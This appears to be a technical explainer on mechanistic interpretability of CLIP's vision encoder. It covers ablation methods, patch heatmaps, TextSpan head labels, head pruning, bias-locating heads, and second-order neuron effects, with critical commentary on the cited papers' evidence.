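Suppose that the MLP in the worked example wrote (2, −1) for every image. Its average over the dataset would also be (2, −1), so mean-ablation would replace the term with itself and accuracy wouldn't change. But the MLP would still add 0.6 more to the cat caption's score than to the dog caption's on every image, and without it the dog caption would score higher on this image, by 3.0 to 2.6. Mean-ablation can't detect a constant contribution that favours some captions, however large it is. The small losses in the table therefore show that the MLPs' direct contributions vary little in ways that help to tell ImageNet classes apart, but those contributions may still be large.

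Replacing the term with zeros would reveal its constant contribution. Researchers who study language models often avoid this because zero is an arbitrary value to the model, not a neutral one (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that zeros can give later components inputs outside their usual range, while the mean preserves whatever the component writes regardless of input. The problem of unusual inputs doesn't apply to an ablation of direct effects, since later layers never receive the altered value.

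Other popular ablation methods also can't show that a component with constant output is useful. Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a different input, which is the same vector if the component is constant. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing the output with the constant that gives the lowest loss. A constant component's own output is one of the candidates, so ablating it this way can never increase the loss.

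### Patch heatmaps

Summing the $c_{i,l,h}$ over layers and heads gives one vector for each position, and its dot product with a caption embedding shows how much that position contributes to the caption's score. These numbers form a heatmap when laid out on the patch grid. Some captions score high everywhere, so Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet class captions. One can also subtract one caption's heatmap from another's to see which parts of the image raise one score more than the other. If the sum covers a single head, the heatmap shows which patches contribute to the score through that head. In a photograph of Paris, the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed to the score for "Photo taken in Paris, France" through a head that specialises in places.

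To test the maps, the team thresholded each into a mask and compared it with hand-drawn outlines of the main object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels correctly labelled as object or background. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area, then averages over the classes. The decomposition reached 75.21% pixel accuracy and 54.50 mIoU. Chefer, Gur and Wolf's 2021 method reached 69.21% and 47.47, and Grad-CAM, an older method, reached 70.27% and 44.50.

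These competing methods compute different quantities. *PCLM* (2026), a paper on locating small objects, explains that Grad-CAM weights an image's spatial activations by gradients, while the 2021 method propagates relevance through the attention layers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) cautions that maps which look alike therefore don't necessarily explain the same thing. The benchmark gives a map a higher score for covering the object. If CLIP recognised a boat partly by the water around it, a faithful map would highlight some of the water and score lower.

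Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* that CLIP does rely on such context. They compared photographs of the same bird species with and without a certain part, such as the tail, visible. CLIP's average score for the name of the part was 15.58 with the part visible and 15.61 without it. In half of the trials, the photographs without the part scored higher. Those photographs included more close-ups, which may have raised their scores, but the test still shows that a high score is poor evidence that the part is in the picture.

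To fix this, they start from the same decomposition, smooth each head's map with a median filter to remove isolated spikes, and then give more weight to heads whose maps overlap with known object outlines. This raised mIoU on the ImageNet segmentation test to 60.22, compared with 57.14 in their own run of the 2023 method. Telling whether a part is present remained hard, with the ImageNet score rising from 0.495 to 0.596, where 0.5 is chance.

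### Segmentation in 2025 and 2026

Current benchmarks require assigning each pixel in a street scene to one of many classes, which is harder than separating one object from its background. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, tested how useful the patch contributions are for this harder task. They kept only the terms from the last layer, summed over heads, and checked whether the patch with the highest score for an object's name fell inside the box around that object. It did 65.7% of the time in CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 68.9% in ViT-L/14, compared with 19.9% and 14.0% when they instead projected the final states of the patches into the joint space.

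The figures for the patches' final states can be low, despite those states containing the most processing, because the embedding doesn't use them and so training never required them to match captions. Liu and colleagues traced the drop within the last layer of ViT-B/16. Attention's output at the patches pointed to the right object 48.9% of the time, but adding it to the vectors already there cut this to 19.2%.

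The raw contributions were weaker at segmentation. They locate image content only roughly, and averaged 25.6 mIoU over five benchmarks with ViT-B/16, though this was still above the 11.9 for the final patch states. The full TraceCLIP method reached 39.8, mostly because of another step that produces coherent regions by letting patches with similar query vectors share information. That step alone reached 37.5.

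Liu and colleagues report gains over the strongest earlier methods that need no training, but their comparison omits some strong ones. TraceCLIP averages about 40.9 over its eight benchmarks with ViT-B/16. *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) had already reported 44.2 over eight benchmarks with the same size of encoder and no other vision model, and 45.4 with ViT-L/14. *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) reports 44.0 without tuning its settings for each dataset. The test procedures differ, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better.

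*CorrCLIPv2* (2026) compares segmentation methods on ten benchmarks. Methods that only modify CLIP's own attention score well below those that use other vision models, and the paper concludes that CLIP's spatial incoherence can't be corrected using CLIP alone. The 2023 decomposition is therefore no longer competitive as a segmentation method, though its value for analysis doesn't depend on how well it segments images.

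### Where the causal tokens are

The heatmaps suggest that CLIP's evidence for a caption lies mostly on the object. A causal tracing study from August 2026, *Where To Look?*, suggests otherwise. It runs CLIP on an image and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt", then on a copy of the image with Gaussian noise. In a third run it feeds in the noisy copy again but restores one activation, at layer $l$ and token $t$, to its value from the clean run. With $s$ for the similarity between image and phrase, the causal contribution is

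$$\Gamma_{l,t}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If noise lowers the similarity from 0.30 to 0.20 and restoring one activation brings it back to 0.25, $\Gamma$ is 0.5.

Over 100 samples, the correlation between a token's $\Gamma$ and its patch's overlap with the box around the described object was 0.062. It was weak at every layer, though it rose slightly in the later ones. In six larger vision-language models, the correlation ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09. The paper concludes that tokens can have a strong causal effect even when their patches don't lie on the object.

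The overlap measure weakens this conclusion because it is the intersection over union of a single patch and the whole box. If the box covers 20 patches, a patch entirely inside it scores only 1/20, or 0.05. The paper's main example is a token with a $\Gamma$ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, so that token may well lie on the object. For large objects, the measure hardly distinguishes between patches inside and outside the box, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Several other highly ranked tokens had no overlap at all, which is better evidence for the conclusion. The paper also doesn't specify which CLIP version it used, so nobody can compare its result with a heatmap from the same model without repeating the work.

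### Why direct and total effects diverge

Even with a better measure, the two methods could disagree without either being wrong, because Gandelsman and colleagues' sum includes only direct effects. $\Gamma$ also includes indirect effects, since restoring an activation can change the output of every later layer.

Suppose a head in layer 5 copies information about a dog's fur from the dog to a patch of grass, and a head in layer 11 carries it from there to the class token. The decomposition credits the layer-11 head and the grass patch. The layer-5 head gets no credit because it wrote nothing at the class token, even though the information would not have arrived without it. Balasubramanian and colleagues make the same point about heatmaps in general, noting that the token in each term is an input to that component, which is not the same as a patch of the original image. A few tokens in plain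 background, called high-norm tokens, collect information about the whole image, and Kazmierczak and colleagues use a median filter to remove them.

Attention weights can also make a token's direct contribution differ from its total effect. The sum treats each $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ as fixed, but the weights depend on the vectors at all positions. A token may contribute little directly and still have a large total effect by drawing attention away from other tokens.

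A head's direct and indirect effects can also cancel. If a head adds 0.04 to a caption's score directly but causes later heads to subtract 0.04, its total effect is zero. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a 2020 study of gender bias in GPT-2, measured direct and indirect effects and found that their sum roughly equals the total effect, though not exactly, because later layers are not linear.

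The ablations of early layers show only that these layers contribute little of use directly to the embedding. CLIP may still need them, because the last four attention layers compute their contributions from vectors that the earlier layers produced. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that they left this indirect influence out.

The two measures should agree most near the end of the network. Restoring a patch token just before the last layer leaves only one attention step and one MLP between it and the embedding, which limits indirect effects. *Where To Look?* found a slight rise in correlation in later layers, which fits this prediction but is too small to confirm it.

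## Naming what attention heads contribute

For every image, the decomposition gives each attention head a vector in the joint embedding space. Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm, TextSpan, that picks captions from a large pool to describe how a head's output differs from image to image. The caption nearest to a single vector would describe the head's output on that image only.

### The TextSpan algorithm

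TextSpan starts from a head's outputs $c_1,\dots,c_K$ on $K$ images and the embeddings $r_1,\dots,r_M$ of $M$ candidate captions. It projects each caption embedding onto the space that the outputs span, so that a caption earns nothing for content the head never writes. It then repeats five steps until it has as many captions as the analyst asked for:

1. Take the dot product of every caption with every head output.
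2. For each caption, compute the variance of its dot products across the images.
3. Choose the caption with the largest variance, $r^*$.
4. Remove the chosen direction from every head output: $c_k \leftarrow c_k-\dfrac{c_k\cdot r^*}{\lVert r^*\rVert^2}\,r^*$.
5. Remove it from every caption in the same way.

Because of the last two steps, each new caption has to account for variation that the earlier ones did not. Principal component analysis would find the directions of largest variance exactly, but those directions would have no names. Restricting the choice to captions provides names, but there is then no formula for the best set, and choosing one caption at a time may miss it.

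Suppose a head outputs (3, 0), (−3, 1) and (0, −1) on three images, and the pool holds three captions. The first round gives these dot products:

| Caption | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" (1, 0) | 3 | −3 | 0 | 6.00 |
| "round" (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 |
| "red ball" (0.7, 0.7) | 2.1 | −1.4 | −0.7 | 2.29 |

TextSpan first selects "red", which accounts for 90% of the total variance of 6.67. Removing that direction leaves head outputs of (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and shortens "red ball" to (0, 0.7). In the second step, "round" has a variance of 0.67 and "red ball" has 0.33, so TextSpan selects "round", which accounts for all the remaining variance.

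"Red ball" ranked second in the first round but is never selected. After "red" is removed, its vector points the same way as the one for "round" and is passed over only because it is shorter. With real captions, the shortened vector may well be selected, and the analyst then reads the full caption even though only what remained of its vector led to the selection. Captions from late rounds are therefore less trustworthy than early ones.

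The second image also has a dot product of −3 with "red". Variance doesn't depend on sign, so a caption labels only one end of an axis. As with mean-ablation, a constant contribution doesn't show up either. TextSpan would return the same list if the head added (0, 5) to all three outputs.

### Heads with a recognisable role

Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan to the 64 heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. ChatGPT wrote the pool of 3,498 general image descriptions. For some heads, the first five captions share an obvious theme. (Layers and heads count from zero, so layer 23 is the last.)

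| Role | Head | Two of its first five captions |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | layer 22, head 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
| Counting | layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
| Shape | layer 22, head 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| Texture | layer 22, head 0 | "Artwork with woven basket design", "Image with houndstooth patterns" |
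| Location | layer 21, head 11 | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |

The paper places the texture captions at layer 22, head 0 in the full listing but at layer 23, head 12 in the main text's selection, so anyone who wants to reuse that head should rerun the algorithm first. The counting head's captions include both quantities of things and numerals, so the captions alone don't show whether the head counts objects, recognises digits or does both.

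To check that the captions capture the important parts of each head's output, the team replaced that output with its projection onto the head's chosen captions and mean-ablated the MLPs and the earlier attention layers. With 60 captions per head, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks. The embedding has 768 dimensions, but a head in this model works through a matrix of rank 64, so its output varies along only about 64 dimensions. Sixty independent directions cover nearly all of that space whatever the captions mean. Comparing different pools gives better evidence. ChatGPT's descriptions gave higher accuracy than the most common English words or random vectors at every size from 10 to 60 captions per head.

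A head with a clear role also gives a specialised measure of similarity. The dot product of its outputs on two images is high when the images share the property it represents, so a colour head retrieves images with matching colours. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) builds this into a tool called CLIP-InterpreT, which covers six models from OpenAI and OpenCLIP. Users can search for similar images using one head or all heads with the same label, find the images that best match a caption using one head, draw a head's heatmap for a caption, and contrast the heatmaps of two captions. Given a photograph of pandas, layer 11, head 7 of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 retrieves pictures with similar colours, while layer 10, head 5 retrieves other animals.

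### Removing the location heads

If a head's label is right, removing the head should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and it tends to rely on the background. The team used the TextSpan captions to identify the heads associated with places and settings, then mean-ablated those heads' direct contributions.

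Ablating heads chosen by their labels raised accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9% in ViT-L/14, from 45.6% to 57.5% in ViT-B/16, and from 37.2% to only 43.3% in ViT-H/14. As a control, the team ablated ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result, which was 57.7% for ViT-L, 52.3% for ViT-B and 37.0% for ViT-H. Ablating the labelled heads beat this demanding control in all three models. But the best random draw gained ten points on ViT-L, so part of the 25-point gain there may not depend on choosing heads by their labels.

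The accuracies for each combination explain much of the difference between the two larger models.

| Bird and background | ViT-L intact | ViT-L ablated | ViT-H intact | ViT-H ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% | 69.8% | 62.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% | 71.0% | 87.9% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% | 96.4% | 98.0% |

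A model that ignored the background would be equally accurate on both backgrounds. The ablation roughly halved the difference in accuracy between them in both ViT-L and ViT-H. For landbirds, it fell from 47 to 22 points in ViT-L and from 25 to 10 in ViT-H. For waterbirds, it fell from 27 to 14 in ViT-L and from 33 to 19 in ViT-H. ViT-H's worst-group accuracy stayed low because the model often fails to recognise waterbirds even on water, and the ablation lowered its accuracy on those images by 7.5 points. ViT-B also lost 5.6 points on waterbirds on water. The background is misleading in half of the combinations of bird and background and helpful in the others, so a model that stops using it will get some images wrong that it used to get right.

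### How consistent the labels are

Many heads have no obvious role. The first five captions for layer 20, head 2 of ViT-L/14 are about a police car, Laos, an alpine chalet, a small object and a desert sandstorm. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that the head may represent nothing coherent, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right ones, or that the head may make sense only in combination with others.

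The caption pool can also make heads look more coherent than they are. After a first run, the team asked ChatGPT for more captions of the kinds that had turned up, such as colours and letters. The pool then contained many captions suited to a head that varies with colour, but may have had only unrelated ones for a head that varies with something like camera focus.

Madasu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how clear the heads' roles are. They labelled five heads by hand, gave these to ChatGPT as examples and had it label the rest. They then counted the share of heads for which at least three captions fitted the label. The share was 56.2% in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 and 45.3% in OpenAI's, compared with between 14.5% and 43.7% in four base-size models. They concluded that larger models are generally easier to interpret. They also measured how often heads share a label, and this score was lower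 in the large models. The paper's text describes OpenAI's large model as more entangled in this sense than OpenAI's base-size models, but its table gives 0.359 for the large model and 0.437 and 0.5 for the base-size ones.

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, replaced the human judgement with a Concept Consistency Score. ChatGPT again labels each head from five TextSpan captions. The score, from 0 to 5, is the number of captions that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet all classify as fitting the label. One of the researchers also judged 100 captions from three CLIP models, and agreement with the language models had a Cohen's kappa above 0.8 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

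By this measure, the share of heads with a perfect score ranges from 16.7% in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to 32.8% in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. Even in the latter, about two thirds of the heads in the last four layers have at least one caption that doesn't fit.

The two papers cover the same six models, but their results don't match. The closest equivalent to the 2024 measure is the share of heads that scored 3 or more. For OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, that share is 77.1%, compared with 16.6% in the earlier paper. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 drops from second to fifth among the six. The change of judges or new labels from ChatGPT could explain the differences, but either way, the claim that larger models have clearer heads depends on an unstable measure.

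A perfect score can also come from a vague label. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 has ten heads with perfect scores, and ChatGPT labelled two of them "Visual", a word that fits almost any description of an image. Other heads with perfect scores were labelled "Descriptions" or "Subjects".

### What happens when the consistent heads go

*Pruning the Paradox* also tests whether consistent heads matter more to the model. The team set the attention weights of selected heads to zero, which removes both a head's direct effect and its influence on later layers. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. "Consistent" heads scored 5, and "inconsistent" heads scored 0 or 1. The number of heads removed is calculated from the published shares.

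| Model | Intact | Consistent heads removed | Inconsistent heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 65.08% | 56.07% (8 heads) | 62.39% (4 heads) |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 54.95% | 53.14% (11 heads) | 53.72% (8 heads) |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 68.22% | 51.70% (10 heads) | 65.38% (4 heads) |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.92% | 65.55% (13 heads) | 72.51% (6 heads) |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 78.28% | 75.66% (16 heads) | 77.55% (11 heads) |
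| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 83.37% | 80.07% (21 heads) | 83.25% (3 heads) |

Removing the consistent heads always lowered accuracy more here, but it also always meant removing more heads. Per head, the losses in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 are similar, at 0.87 and 0.74 points. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, removing the same model's 6 inconsistent heads lowered accuracy from 82.82% to 75.38%, while removing its 13 consistent heads lowered it only to 78.91%.

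Madasu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by removing equal numbers of random heads, excluding the consistent ones, and averaging five runs. The consistent heads still mattered more on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food-101, though by a smaller margin in the larger models. However, they don't report matching the random heads by layer. Six of the ten consistent heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 are in the last layer, while most of the heads available for the random draw are in earlier layers, where direct effects tend to be smaller. The consistent heads may therefore seem more important partly because so many of them are in the last layer.

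A more specific test avoids part of this problem by removing only the consistent heads with a given label and checking whether accuracy on the matching task falls. In ViT-B/16, removing location heads cut accuracy at naming the country where a photograph was taken from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads with unrelated labels had little effect. The Waterbirds ablation removed similar heads and improved accuracy, because whether a location head helps or harms depends on whether the location is evidence for the right answer.

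Pruning sometimes helped without any such explanation. On a test of pet breeds, OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 improved from 54.1% to 56.12% after its consistent heads were pruned, and to 57.16% after its inconsistent heads were pruned instead.

Madasu and colleagues also argue that consistent heads carry social bias. They matched captions naming 104 occupations with photographs of faces and measured how far the most over-represented group exceeded its expected share among the top matches. Removing the consistent heads lowered this skew for race from 64.61 to 55.55 in OpenAI's ViT-B/16. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14 it rose slightly, from 59.28 to 59.75, although they describe the reduction as consistent across all models. The published figures compare only the intact and pruned models, with no control that removes random heads. Pruning also hurt ViT-B/16 most on CIFAR-100, and a model that is worse at matching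 captions to faces may show less skew for that reason alone.

### Reading a head from its weights

TextSpan describes a head's behaviour on a particular set of images. If the set contains no snow, TextSpan can't discover that a head responds to snow. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid this by analysing the matrix that determines what a head copies. Singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, splits the matrix into separate channels, so that the head turns an input vector $z$ into

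$$\sum_{i=1}^{64}\sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot z)\,v_i$$

before attention weights the result. Channel $i$ measures how much of direction $u_i$ the input contains and writes that amount of direction $v_i$, scaled by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The last four layers of ViT-L/14 contain 4,096 such channels.

To name a channel, the method projects $v_i$ into the joint embedding space and approximates it as a sum of a few concepts with positive weights. The concepts come from ConceptNet, a public collection of over a million words and phrases. Choosing them purely for accuracy tends to give an incoherent list, so each candidate $\gamma$ gets the score

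$$r\cdot\gamma+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{\gamma'\in S}\gamma\cdot\gamma'$$

where $r$ is the part of $v_i$ still unexplained, $S$ is the set of concepts chosen so far, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method prefers concepts that resemble those already chosen.

In OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, the strongest channel of layer 22, head 7 is described by five winter phrases, including "late december" and "winterwear". TextSpan's captions for the same head cover all four seasons. The two methods also agree on other heads, but the newer one separates concepts that TextSpan groups together. In one colour head, for example, it finds separate channels for red, purple and blue. Gentile and colleagues also show colour heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14, which suggests that similar roles recur across models under different head numbers. These are selected examples, so they don't establish how many of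 one model's head roles recur in another.

Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free, but only the step that finds the channels fully is. The naming step subtracts an average image embedding, computed from a dataset of 12 million images, to compensate for the modality gap. The weights also can't show how often the head uses a channel on real images, because that depends on the inputs and on where the head attends. Flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ changes nothing, but the concepts must have positive weights, so the words describe only one end of each direction, as TextSpan's do.

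Channels allow finer edits than whole heads. For Waterbirds, a language model rated how strongly each channel's concepts related to backgrounds or locations, and the team set the singular values of the related channels to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random channels gave 45.1%. In the team's comparison, replacing the outputs of the TextSpan heads with zeros gave 68.0%. Gandelsman and colleagues reported 72.9% using mean-ablation instead, so these results don't establish that the finer edit works better.

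Other edits had little effect. One suppressed channels related to violence, nudity and similar content so that the model would retrieve safe images even for unsafe captions. The right safe image then appeared in the top ten 29.5% of the time, up from 29.3%, while Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3%. Strengthening the channels relevant to a classification task improved results by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three datasets.

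### Looking for demographic bias

*Pruning the Paradox* removed every consistent head at once, so its test can't show which of them carry bias. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, searched for individual heads that carry bias in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. The model sorted 25,416 photographs of people into 42 occupations with 64.30% accuracy. It classified 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the male doctors.

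For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's output over all photographs of that occupation. They compared this average with the caption embeddings for the occupation and for demographic terms such as "woman" or "elderly". They flagged a head as suspect if its average matched one demographic group clearly better than the others and was also related to the occupation. Separately, they added the occupations and demographic terms to TextSpan's pool to check whether a term such as "female" would appear among a head's first 20 captions.

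For gender, the search found four heads in the last three layers. Yasser and colleagues measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the predicted occupation is unrelated to gender and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. Mean-ablating the four heads lowered it from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy by 0.42%. One head in the last layer produced most of the improvement in the most stereotyped occupations. For age, ablating the heads the search found had weaker and less consistent effects, and the team suspects the model encodes age bias more diffusely.

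The reduction for gender is about 5% of the original bias, and the selection procedure probably overstates it. The team tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds for flagging suspect heads and kept the one that lowered bias most on the same photographs without reducing accuracy. They acknowledge the risk of circularity and point to a control in which they repeated the test ten times with random heads from the same layers and did not reproduce the effect. That control rules out a general effect of removing heads from late layers. But it compares the best of many settings with an average of random draws, so a test on photographs not used in the selection would be more convincing.

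Yasser and colleagues present ablation as a way to locate bias but advise against using it to correct bias. In their experiments, removing a head that favoured one group could shift the model's errors towards another group.

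## Following a neuron's effect through later attention heads

In a ViT-B/16, the MLPs have about twice as many weights as the attention layers, but mean-ablating their direct contributions to the embedding lowers ImageNet accuracy by only 3.2 points, and by less in larger models. This ablation covers only what the neurons add at the class token. Neurons also fire at the image patches, and what they add there can reach the embedding only if a later attention head carries it to the class token.

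In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) traced how neurons contribute to the output through later attention heads. They call this contribution the second-order effect and a neuron's direct contribution the first-order effect. Most of their experiments use OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which splits an image into 49 patches and has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each.

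### Deriving the second-order effect

Neuron $n$ in layer $l$ has an activation $p_i^{l,n}(I)$ at each token $i$ of image $I$. It adds $p_i^{l,n}(I)\,w^{l,n}$ to the residual stream there, where $w^{l,n}$ is the neuron's column in the MLP's output matrix. Head $h$ in a later layer $l'$ reads that vector, transforms it with its matrix $W_{VO}^{l',h}$ and copies it to the class token with attention weight $\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)$. Summing over tokens and later heads, and projecting with $P$ into the joint embedding space, gives

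$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{K}\big(p_i^{l,n}(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\,\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big)$$

The first bracket is a number that changes with the image, and the second is a vector that depends only on the model's weights. Layer normalisation adds scale factors and shifts. The team splits the shifts equally among the neurons, much as they were split among the terms in the 2023 decomposition.

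Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at one patch and 0 everywhere else, and two later heads read it. Head A turns the neuron's vector into (1, 0) in the joint space and head B turns it into (0, 1). If the class token attends to the patch with a weight of 0.5 in head A and 0.1 in head B, the second-order effect is

$$2\times0.5\times(1,0)+2\times0.1\times(0,1)=(1.0,\,0.2)$$

If the two attention weights were swapped, it would be (0.2, 1.0). The same activation can therefore push the embedding in different directions on different images, though experiments would have to test whether it does so in practice.

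### Which neurons matter, and on which images

To measure how much each layer's second-order effects matter, the team replaced each effect in the layer with its mean over about 5,000 ImageNet images. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10 (counting from zero), just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. In a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data, the largest drop was smaller and the losses were spread over more layers.

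In layer 9 of ViT-B/32, removing the neurons' effect through later attention heads cut accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations with averages cut it only to 52.3%, even though this removes everything specific to the image from the neurons and changes the input to every later layer. The first ablation does more damage because it edits only the final sum. Later layers still receive layer 9's original output, so they can't compensate for the loss.

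Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, which other researchers had described in language models, but they don't identify which parts of CLIP do the repairing. The 52.3% is the better guide to what would happen if someone disabled the layer's neurons, while the 29.6% reflects how much those neurons had contributed to the finished embedding.

The team concluded that each neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. They ranked images by the size of a neuron's second-order effect and found that replacing the effect with its mean on most images changed accuracy little, while replacing it on only the 100 top-ranked images lowered accuracy significantly. Since different neurons matter on different images, dozens in a layer could still matter for any one photograph (2% of 3,072 is about 61).

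They then tested whether a neuron always pushes in the same direction. They took the images on which its effect was largest, computed the first principal component $r_n^l$ (the direction along which the effects varied most), and approximated every effect as

$$\phi_n^l(I)\approx x_n^l(I)\,r_n^l+b_n^l$$

where $x$ is a number for each image and $b$ is the average effect. Replacing all the effects in a layer with this approximation hardly changed accuracy.

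In layer 9, however, the first component explained only 48.2% of the variance, and ImageNet classification does not need the rest. For indirect effects, meaning the changes in the embedding when the neuron's activations are altered, it explained 11.0%. Gandelsman and colleagues count this as an advantage of the second-order view, but part of the advantage follows from how second-order effects are defined. Only 24 heads come after a layer-9 neuron, so apart from small normalisation terms its second-order effect is a weighted sum of 24 fixed vectors, whereas an indirect effect can point anywhere in the 512-dimensional space.

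### Writing a neuron as a sum of captions

Because $r_n^l$ lies in the joint embedding space, the team could approximate it with caption embeddings:

$$r_n^l\approx\sum_j\gamma_j^{l,n}\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

Here $M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$ is the embedding of caption $t_j$, and only $m$ of the coefficients $\gamma$ are nonzero. The team used orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the caption that best matches the unexplained part of the vector and refits all the coefficients. TextSpan selects captions that capture how a head's output varies, whereas this procedure approximates a single vector. It also allows negative coefficients.

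The captions came from the 10,000 or 30,000 most common English words, or from about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. With 128 captions per neuron, accuracy approached that of the original model. Full descriptions did better than single words when each neuron had few captions, but not when it had many. As with TextSpan's 60 captions per head, high accuracy with so many captions is weak evidence that they are good names.

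For example, these are the top four entries from each pool for neuron 2914 in layer 9, all with positive coefficients.

| Image descriptions | Common words |
|---|---|
| "Photo that features a stretch limousine" | "motorhome" |
| "Image capturing a suit with pinstripes" | "yacht" |
| "Caricature with a celebrity endorsing the brand" | "cirrus" |
| "Image showcasing a Bullmastiff's prominent neck folds" | "cabriolet" |

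The images on which this neuron has its largest effects include both cars and boats, so the neuron is polysemantic. The lists also contain vehicle terms, including "yacht", which matches the boats. The team's results don't explain the Bullmastiff, which may reflect another of the neuron's meanings or may just be a caption that improved the fit.

The signs are also hard to interpret. For neuron 974, the word list has "runners" and "races" as positive and "dolphin" as negative, while the list of descriptions has a race as negative and a hammerhead shark as positive. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the two lists may describe the same axis with its sign flipped. Either way, we can't tell from them whether the neuron pushes embeddings towards races or away from them.

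Unlike a ranking of the images that most excite a neuron, these labels describe the neuron's effect on the output. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MICLIP*, argue that ranking methods wrongly assume that a larger activation means the concept is more strongly present, when even a negative activation can support a prediction. They say the second-order method traces causal influence but works only for CLIP. Their alternative trains a linear map from a vision model's activations to CLIP's embedding space, using both the input images and the model's predicted labels. It applies to more models, but the map is learned from correlations, so interventions are still needed to confirm its labels.

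### Fooling CLIP with a neuron's other meanings

If one neuron promotes both elephants and dogs, adding an elephant to a picture of a cat might make CLIP answer "dog". Gandelsman and colleagues used this idea to test their descriptions. For each pair of classes, they picked the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions best matched the difference between the two caption embeddings, and took the 25 words that contributed most through those neurons. The language model LLaMA3 wrote scene descriptions combining these words with the correct class, and an image generator drew the scenes. They removed by hand any image that contained the wrong class or lacked the correct one.

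The table shows how many of 100 images fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs. The "Similar words" method picks the words whose embeddings best match the difference between the classes, without using the neurons.

| Pictured → CLIP's answer | Random neurons | Similar words | Indirect effects | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 22.7 |
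| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

The attack is weak, since CLIP classified at least 92% of the images correctly in four of the five tasks. The results are more useful as evidence about the labels, because the second-order words did best in every task. Their lead is clear for dogs and deer, but for birds and frogs they beat similar words by only 3.0 images, less than the standard deviation of the second-order result (4.5).

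### Segmenting objects with neurons

The same directions can locate objects. The team selected the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest absolute dot products with a class name's embedding, then averaged these neurons' activation maps and thresholded the result. On ImageNet-Segmentation, this gave 78.1% pixel accuracy and 59.0 mIoU, compared with 76.5% and 58.1 for the 2023 decomposition.

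The new maps cover more of each object, while the older ones highlight distinctive parts. The new maps show where the selected neurons fire but leave out the attention weights, so a bright patch may not have contributed to the embedding. They work well for segmentation, but a map of the attention-weighted terms is better for explaining a particular answer.

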